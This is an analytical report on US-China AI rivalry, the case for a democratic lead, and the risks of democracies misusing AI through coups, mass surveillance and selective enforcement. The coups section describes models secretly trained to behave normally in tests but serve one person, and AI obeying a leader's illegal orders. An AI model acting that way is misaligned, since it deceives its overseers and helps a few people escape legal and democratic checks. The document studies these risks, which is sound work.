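# Democratic states with advanced AI as a safety concern, and the argument that rivalry drives reckless deployment

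## The two claims and the terms they need

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, including military, intelligence and research work. The strongest current systems are called frontier models. American companies build the best of them, and Chinese companies are some months behind. That is why much of the writing on AI and geopolitics is about which kind of government will lead. The usual assumption is that powerful AI is dangerous in the hands of autocracies and safe, or at least much safer, in the hands of democracies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues bluntly that responsibility for shaping the technology "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes."

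Two claims challenge this assumption. The misuse claim is that democratic governments could turn advanced AI against their own people or other countries. Misuse is harm from AI that works as its operators intend, so better engineering does not prevent it. The rivalry claim is that competition between states pushes all of them, democracies included, to build and deploy AI before it is safe. This claim mostly concerns accidents and loss of control, meaning harm from AI that acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can readily correct or stop.

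A person can believe either claim without the other. A well-meaning government could still field an untested system because it expects a rival to do the same, and a government with no rival could use AI to crush its opposition. But each problem makes the other worse. Fear of a rival gives a government a strong excuse to take on new powers with little scrutiny, and a rival that fears what a democracy would do with a large lead has a reason to hurry. The argument for racing also assumes that the misuse claim is false. People who would accept some risk of disaster to stay ahead of an autocracy do so because they trust the democracy to use its lead well. If that trust is even partly misplaced, winning is worth less and the risk is harder to justify.

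### How a democracy with advanced AI could do harm

In a democratic state, voters choose and can remove the government in contested elections, and other bodies can restrain it between elections. If a president orders something illegal, courts may rule against it, the legislature may refuse to fund it, newspapers may expose it, or officers may refuse to carry it out. These checks on government are the main reason people trust democracies more than autocracies with dangerous tools. Countries differ in how strong their checks are and can lose them, so being democratic is a matter of degree. In the AI debate, "democracy" nearly always means the United States, with allies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supplying chips and chipmaking machines.

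Officials can restrain a state by refusing orders only while it needs people to carry them out. Anthropic argues that the reach of autocracies has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove that dependence. A democracy that hands surveillance or policing to software also loses the possibility that officials will refuse, though it keeps its courts and elections.

The first danger is misuse. Suppose an elected government facing large protests has an AI system read the messages of everyone who attended, identify the organisers and draft charges against them. The system makes no mistakes, and the harm is what the government ordered. Anthropic cites a real case of misuse in Xinjiang, in western China, where state security agencies have deployed facial recognition, biometric data collection and communications surveillance together. The paper's examples of misuse all come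 from China, so although they are good evidence of what the tools can do, they provide no evidence about whether an elected government would refrain from using them.

A democracy can also do harm through haste. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) gives a small example. The White House planned to issue an executive order on May 21, 2026 under which developers could voluntarily submit advanced models to federal agencies for review before release. It postponed the order at the last moment, and President Trump told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. On June 2 he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models 30 days before release. Accidents become more likely when leaders put keeping a lead ahead of a safety check in this way. However, Ferguson also cites a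 report that opposition from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks caused the postponement, so China may have been the public reason more than the real one.

The remaining danger is how others respond to a democracy's power. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. At least some of the use was plainly defensive: the model helped fix more security bugs in the Firefox web browser in a month than were fixed in all of 2025. But a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic saw the model as a weapon, writing that while China was still sharpening its swords, the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun." The analyst's view may not be the Chinese government's, and Anthropic uses the quote to argue that keeping the American lead is urgent. But if officials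 in Beijing see the model the same way, their natural response is to quickly build one of their own.

This report separates these dangers because they call for different remedies. Stronger courts do not make an untested model safer, for example, and a thoroughly tested model under perfect democratic control can still frighten another country into acting recklessly.

### Dilemmas and decisive advantage

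The Mythos episode is close to a textbook security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to defend itself look like a threat to another, which responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. AI lends itself to this problem because finding a security hole takes the same skill whether the aim is to patch it or to break in, and an outsider can't tell from the model what its owners intend. An AI race results when each state speeds up its AI work because it fears that a rival will get there first.

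Whether a race is avoidable depends on what the states want, and two simple models from game theory describe the possibilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids falling behind if the rival races. So both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Promises do little to prevent this, since each side gains by breaking its own. The states would have to change the consequences, for example with penalties that leave a cheater worse off.

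In a trust dilemma, each side prefers shared restraint to any other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. It can look identical to a prisoner's dilemma from outside, with two governments hurrying and blaming each other, but it is much easier to get out of. Good information about the other side may be enough, which is why so much of the debate is about verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement. A government is closer to a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks winning alone would be a triumph, and closer to a trust dilemma if it thinks a hurried winner would probably lose control of its own AI, since it then has little to gain from cheating.

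How much a state could gain by winning depends heavily on whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to overpower all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in this outcome expect it to happen. They expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do most or all of AI research. Whoever gets there first would pull further ahead every month, so that even a small initial lead would become impossible to close. The leader would then use its AI to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. With these, it could force every other country to stop its AI program, by threats or by attack.

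Each step is open to dispute. Amadori and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the operators keep control of what they have built. Many experts also expect very fast progress but think humans will lose control of such systems, in which case no state would win the race. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without giving one state dominance over the rest. The disagreement matters to both claims because a democracy with a decisive advantage would face no outside check on misuse, and a rival that believed such an advantage was near would have strong reason to take risks to prevent it.

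The size of the present lead also matters because a state could use part of it for safety work. A lead is the time by which one state's AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A country two years ahead can do a good deal of pacing alone and keep its lead, but a country three months ahead probably can't unless its rival slows down too.

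### Who is ahead, and by how much

The current gap for public models is roughly three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built to track progress over time. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 337. An American model had first reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

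Strictly, this is a gap between open and closed models, and it is also a gap between China and the United States only because the best open model happens to be Chinese. Raschka puts the lag at 64 days, based on Moonshot's publication of the weights on November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on October 23, which would make the lag 52 days. On another Artificial Analysis scale that Willison cites, the model was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 rather than level with it, and second only to Claude Opus 5.5.

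Most earlier estimates were longer. Epoch AI, an AI research group, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 on its own capabilities index, with a range of four to fourteen. For the first months of 2026, it put the average lag of open-weight models at four months. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested that the lag had fallen from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). But that figure measures a difference in scores, and even a small difference can take months to make up. Whether a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends on how many months ahead it is.

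The gap also depends on the skill. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3, which appeared ten weeks later, rivaled the best American models in general use but did much worse at hacking. British and American government testers examined it jointly, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark in which the model is given a software vulnerability and has to write a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

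Capability levels have since changed, though the gap in months apparently hasn't changed much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has broadly held. Kimi, a Chinese model released in October, does about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos, an American model from June.

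All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Companies hold stronger models than they release, and Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. Raschka warns that labs may have reached any given score earlier in private. The gap between the two countries' best systems could therefore be larger or smaller than three months, and nobody outside the companies is in a good position to know.

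The American lead in computing power (compute) is far wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its research, about 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch bases this estimate on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead added up the performance of known AI supercomputers and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China.

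The Chinese numbers are less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat theirs as lower bounds because data on China's computing infrastructure are so opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. The trend is clearer. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper, but Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch thinks that figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

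It is odd that China is only three months behind with a seventh of the compute. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with world-class talent but attributes their closeness mainly to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in this explanation. In a December essay, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar division for a different purpose. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States, and ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Insofar as Chinese models improve by learning from American ones, a slower American frontier would slow them too, and a three-month lead would last for more than three months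 of pacing. Homegrown progress would continue during the slowdown, so the lead would run out insofar as China relies on it.

Governments own little advanced AI themselves. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So for now, "a democracy with advanced AI" is a country whose companies have it. A government that wants to use it, well or badly, has to buy it, borrow it or compel someone to hand it over.

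Ferguson distinguishes a race between about five companies, of which perhaps only two matter, from a race between two superpowers. He thinks easing the rivalry between the superpowers would relieve some of the pressure on the companies. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" for the contest between states because it suggests a finish line, but it also expects that contest to affect companies. If Chinese labs were close behind, it expects American firms would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Ferguson and Anthropic may both be right, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be trying to beat one another to market if every Chinese lab closed. A rushed release by one of them therefore supports the rivalry claim only if fear of another state contributed to it.

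## The case for a democratic lead in AI

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). Many people who want the United States to stay ahead offer no further argument. A more careful argument comes from people who also think that AI could escape human control and that democracies could abuse it, and who want a lead partly to allow time to make AI safe.

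Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an early case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), added limits on what democracies should do with AI, and Anthropic's *2028* paper turned the argument into a policy program in May.

### Why it might matter who is ahead

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. He expects such a lead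 to overcome even nuclear deterrence, since better sensors could find the quietest submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch. Amodei is less sure that deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

No past dictatorship has been permanent, but Aschenbrenner fears that an autocracy with advanced AI could be, because a robotic army and police programmed to obey one leader would end the risk of coups and rebellions. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers democracies for their ability to correct their own mistakes rather than for their values. That is a good reason, but a democratic leader with a perfectly obedient army could also escape correction, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist.

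Amodei argues that other countries could defend themselves with drones, cyberdefences and protection against propaganda only if their AI were about as good as the attacker's. A balance of power might not last either, because AI that builds better AI could let the leader extend its lead. That last point has more support now than when he wrote. By September, Amodei (2026) was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

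But so far the leaders haven't pulled away. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Publicly released Chinese models are still only about three months behind. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the loop may have barely started and the gap between unreleased models may be larger. Still, nobody has yet seen the runaway lead the argument relies on.

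Amodei also thinks that a balance of power would be bad even if it held, because autocracies with powerful AI could leave one another alone and repress their own people indefinitely. He is right that a balance wouldn't help those people, but a democratic lead wouldn't either unless the democracies used it against the autocracies. Amodei accepts this. He wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wants democratic intelligence services to weaken them from the inside. These aims go beyond defence, and the Chinese government would recognise that.

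Each step could fail separately. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025), an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that people tend to run together:

- AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the one that got it.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Trying is still the best choice once rivals have reacted.

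Mateusz mostly doubts the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still couldn't impose its will on them, so even a large lead over China might not be decisive. The two countries could end up in something like the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons. There would still be a weaker case for leading, since any democracy would rather have a military edge than face one. But much less risk would be worth taking to avoid losing, because losing would be a setback rather than the end of freedom.

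### How a lead could buy time

The safety argument is based on the danger of a close race. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with a two-month lead would have no margin and would rush through the most dangerous period of AI development for fear that its rival would overtake it. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

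Amodei gave nearly the same numbers in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, saying that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on safety. He also pointed out that a country can stay ahead by speeding up, which uses time that a careful developer needs, or by holding its rival back, which adds to that time. He therefore relies mainly on export controls, which stop China from buying advanced chips and the machines that make them, though he expects some acceleration to be necessary. He conceded that the plan might be futile. In the January essay he calls the time gained a "buffer" that democracies can use, and thinks it would last a few years at most because China will eventually make its own chips.

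A lead over China wouldn't stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all of them, which isn't possible for the United States and China. A lead also makes such a law easier to pass. Opponents of AI regulation often say that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and Amodei thinks they are right while the two countries are level.

Aschenbrenner thinks it is fanciful to hope for a safety treaty in which the United States and China agree to slow down together. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could secure that lead by cheating. Aschenbrenner would negotiate only once it was clear that the United States was going to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs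 and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. Anthropic is more open than Aschenbrenner to talks now, but it also thinks they would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

On these numbers the United States has almost no time to spare, since its present lead is close to Aschenbrenner's worst case. The argument therefore supports creating a buffer first, but it gives little guidance on what to do if advanced AI arrives before the buffer exists. Aschenbrenner also warns that keeping a lead depends on security. If Chinese spies can copy a finished model, China catches up immediately and could then move faster by being less careful.

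This view is easy to confuse with a simpler one that treats speed as the aim. President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against Amodei. Both Trump and Amodei want to keep China away from the AI frontier, but Trump treats safeguards as a threat to the American lead, while Amodei wants the lead so that the country has room to adopt safeguards.

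### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's program depends on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In the *2028* paper, the company expects an advantage in computing power to grow, because a lab with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and the resulting models then help with the research. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's output, already tiny next to Nvidia's, will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

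The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, Washington has stopped most chip smuggling, closed off Chinese labs' use of foreign data centres, and made it hard for them to train on the outputs of American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, most of the world economy runs on it, and Beijing has good reason to bargain. The paper also supports promoting exports of American AI, an aim of the White House's AI Action Plan.

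In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind, much as they are in December 2026. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure, and it wins over much of the developing world with cheap models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs would be worse custodians of frontier AI. By its count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This large gap concerns misuse by customers, and is weak evidence of which country's labs are more likely to lose control of a system.

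It is unclear whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is realistic. The sevenfold advantage in computing power that Epoch AI estimates has given the United States a lead of only about three months so far. Increasing that advantage to elevenfold would not obviously extend the lead to a year or more. Most of the extra lead would have to come from keeping Chinese labs away from the outputs of American models, which are much harder to track than chips.

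The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), rejects the choice between two scenarios. Anthropic expects an army to put a new AI capability into the field in weeks. Ding has studied how more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies spread, and found that they took far longer. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI is similar, 2028 matters little as a deadline.

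Ding mocks AI companies for always putting transformative AI two years away, but this year's acceleration counts against that criticism. Ding's point about armies is stronger, because an army with a better model still has to retrain officers and build drones. Hacking is an exception, since Firefox's developers were fixing bugs with Mythos Preview within weeks of getting it, and an attacker could presumably have moved as quickly.

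### What Amodei would let democracies do

Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power, judging them by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first. "Democracies competitive in AI" come second, ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies, including his own, even though he argues in the same essay for arming those democracies. He includes them because AI tools need very few people to run them, so a government could get round the safeguards that normally keep its army and spies from turning on the population. He says some of those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

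Amodei compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks the body itself. He would therefore use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries."

He then applies this rule to four uses of AI. He rules out two of them entirely, mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda. He doesn't think existing American law is enough to prevent such surveillance, because the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through all those recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

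He would only restrict the other two, fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. Drones have been key to Ukraine's defence, for example, though most are not yet fully autonomous. He worries most about a drone army with too few "fingers on the button", which a handful of people could command without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly.

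These limits mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. A government could obey both bans and still use autonomous weapons to bully a neighbour. Amodei partly addresses this by suggesting that some offensive uses of such weapons should count as crimes against humanity, but he doesn't say which ones. Much of his rule also depends on a government recognising when it has started to resemble its adversaries, and it would probably be least willing to admit this once it had.

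### Objections and replies

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he complains that nobody says what the lead is in, how big it must be or how long it must last. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The gaps that matter are specific, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side can't detect or recover from. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking illustrates why a general ranking can mislead.

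Anthropic divides the contest into model intelligence, adoption at home, sales abroad and political resilience. It calls intelligence the most important and puts the desired lead at 12 to 24 months. But it doesn't explain how a better model would lead to military domination when drones also need minerals, factories and trained units. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. I don't think this is a contradiction, because in the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and that they could dominate democracies if they kept control.

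A harder problem for the safety argument is that a country with enough of a lead to be cautious may use it to go even faster. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that no one is using it to slow down. Ding doubts that a large American lead would make outcomes safer at all. Amodei's later essays partly address the problem, since he now wants the law to slow AI development by up to the size of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he can't commit a government to slowing down, and the current president sees guardrails as a burden.

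Export controls may also provoke the rival they are meant to slow. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, describes the dilemma in a column for the think tank CSIS, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026). Loose controls let technology leak to adversaries, but tight ones cost American firms the revenue they need to develop their next products and push other countries to develop substitutes, as he says happened with night vision equipment, satellites and semiconductors. He compares the contest to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and he prefers running faster. Amodei faces the same choice but leans toward slowing the rival, because faster development leaves less time for safety.

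Anthropic replies that China launched its big chip programs years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. Amodei adds that China is determined to build its own chips whatever America sells it. He and Ding disagree mainly about timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to be over by 2030 at the latest. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, the controls will have helped to create a Chinese chip industry that future controls can't affect. Huawei's tiny output supports Amodei's case for the next few years. Even in that period, Ding says, tighter controls would immediately make China less likely to cooperate on safety.

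China could also respond with force. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to matching human abilities in all areas. Washington may regard its lead as a safety margin, but Beijing could see it as a reason to attack before it is too late. The deal Aschenbrenner would offer China is partly meant to prevent such an attack. But the United States would be making the offer just when China had the most reason to strike, and the United States could break its word without consequences. Amodei makes such a promise harder to believe by raising the possibility that people can't accept autocracy once powerful AI exists.

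In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026), a response to Amodei, the left-wing magazine Current Affairs attacks the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, while other countries should care whether it is aggressive. By that test, the magazine considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after September 11 and the capture of Venezuela's president. It also says Amodei's earlier call for an "entente" of democracies recalls 1914, and accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma.

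Amodei could fairly reply that repression inside China matters too, and he does say that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. He could also say that China's past restraint is a poor guide to what it would do with overwhelming power, though the same is true of American restraint. His case for trusting democracies rests largely on courts and elections that hold governments accountable to their own citizens. Those checks protect foreigners much less, because foreigners can't vote in American elections.

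## The case that democracies with advanced AI are themselves a danger

Elections and courts restrain a democratic government, and so do the people who work for it, because they can refuse to do what it asks. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of people who supported President Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters talked to the Treasury Secretary, locked the list in a safe and did not act on it. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who were passive in carrying out their orders.

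A leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs a lot of help. Analysts have to pick the targets, officials draft the papers, and police make the arrests. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist, and a plan that needs thousands of people will probably reach someone who does. As AI takes over more of the work, the leader needs fewer people to agree and can choose them for their loyalty. The danger depends on whose intentions the AI follows, because successful alignment (getting AI to do what someone intends) would look like an army of extremely obedient workers, as the podcaster Dwarkesh points out in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*.

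An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), applies the argument to the IRS, the agency Nixon tried to use. If AI agents did the agency's work, its leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale, and current models can already do much of that work or come close. Even a well-behaved agent might not object, because it would see only one file and an order to audit it, whereas Walters could see what his list was for. An agent may also know nothing beyond its task, while a human auditor reads the news outside work.

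People's refusal to carry out orders has never been a reliable check on governments. Chinese soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and East Germany recruited one percent of its population as informants. But East Germany still had to recruit and manage them, and its border guards didn't shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall in November 1989. AI would remove a check that sometimes works, which matters most where other checks are already weak.

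Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need pushed states to provide schools and extend political rights. It compares a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can buy the loyalty of its elites and army and has less reason to listen to anyone else. Norway complicates this comparison because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. But it already had strong institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has beforehand matter a great deal.

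### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

The simplest danger is that AI systems could be loyal to a leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the president's instructions, even illegal ones. Each replacement might be cheaper and more effective than the person who had the job, so it would be easy to defend at the time. By the end, the president would have a personal army without anyone having staged a coup.

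Hidden loyalties in AI models would let someone without formal power do the same. A company executive, or a spy inside the company, could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve one person at a critical moment. If the army and police adopted that model, they would be installing the systems that would carry out the plot. AI systems also increasingly help build their successors, so they could pass the loyalty on.

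Exclusive access to advanced AI would make a small group far better at hacking, weapons design and strategic planning than anyone who might stop them. The group would have something like a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without anyone planning it. Companies use their strongest systems internally first, mainly to speed up their own research, and competition gives them reasons to keep those systems private for longer. Power could then build up without voters or most officials seeing it. A government that took control of such a company, or quietly became its only customer, would get the same access.

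Nobody has attempted such a coup, and armies still consist mostly of people. A group that could hack any computer system would still need people or machines to control the streets. The danger also shrinks if several agencies and companies have comparable AI, since each could use its own to resist the others. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to share access among independent bodies, audit models for hidden loyalties, and require government AI to put the law above any individual's orders.

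### Watching everyone

A government that can make opposition hopeless doesn't need a coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which relying on people to staff the police, intelligence services and armed forces restrains a government. If it treats the population they come from too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and it could let the state predict unrest and shut it down before a protest put pressure on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state might look well run, with less crime and better public services, so its citizens could lose their last means of resisting it without noticing.

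The main obstacle to watching everyone has been labour. Amodei's worry about recording public conversations illustrates this. If each of 340 million Americans talked for ten minutes a day within range of a microphone in a public place, they would produce about 57 million hours of speech a day. To listen to all of it, the government would need seven million people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year, more than twice its civilian workforce.

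Ten minutes of talk comes to roughly 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dwarkesh puts the price of running a fairly good open model at ten cents per million tokens. At that price, a model could read a transcript of everything for about $68,000 a day, or $25 million a year, and the seven million listeners would no longer be needed. Microphones and transcription would cost extra, probably far more than the reading.

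Dwarkesh makes a similar estimate for video. There are about 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States, and using a model to process one frame from each every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year. If prices fall tenfold a year, as he assumes, the cost would drop to $300 million within two years. He leaves out the work of getting the footage, which is considerable because many of the cameras are privately owned.

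Automated sorting also makes mistakes. If one American in 10,000 is organising opposition, a system that classifies 99% of people correctly will find nearly all of the 34,000 organisers and wrongly flag about 3.4 million other people. A police force that has to prove its cases in court would have too many false leads to investigate, at least until a better model rechecked them. A government that only wanted to frighten people, or keep them out of public jobs, might not care about the errors. Amodei fears something subtler, a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

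Unlike the hypothetical microphones, the market in personal data already exists. In a 2018 case about 127 days of one person's movements, the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get location records from a phone company. The FBI has told the Senate that it still buys location data from other companies without a warrant, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). In July Techdirt also described a leaked list of tools available to US immigration officers, including facial recognition apps and location data harvested from smartphones. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) wants Congress to make federal police disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

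These purchases don't require AI, but AI makes them much more useful. A location trail shows where a phone is kept overnight, which church or clinic its owner visits, and who else was at a meeting. An analyst could work this out for one suspect, and a model could do it for everyone in the database. The OpenAI employee cites research by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified people from supposedly anonymous text, so removing names offers less protection than it used to. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's commercial AI models could become a surveillance tool against Americans. This is evidence of what a democratic government could do with data it can already get, but it doesn't establish that any agency has put the whole population under AI surveillance.

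### Erosion by an elected government

Since the end of the Cold War, elected leaders have ended more democracies than generals have. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls the usual method executive aggrandizement, in which a leader weakens the checks on government one at a time, mostly by legal means, while continuing to hold elections. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that authoritarian practices also occur in democracies, and that AI makes them cheaper, extends their reach and hides who is responsible, though it doesn't create them.

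Selective enforcement is probably the easiest of these practices to automate. Many people have made a mistake on a tax return, a permit or a benefits claim, and get away with it because no agency can check everything. An agency that could check everything could find a genuine case against almost anyone, and its leaders could then choose which cases to pursue. Each case might hold up in court, and a judge would have to look at thousands of them together to see that the agency kept pursuing the government's critics.

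Governments also have ordinary reasons to automate their offices. AI costs less than staff and works around the clock, and officials may fear that rival countries will pull ahead if they don't adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems the government can control don't take bribes or build power bases of their own. A well-meaning government could therefore replace most of the people who might refuse an order, and leave the automated offices to a less scrupulous successor.

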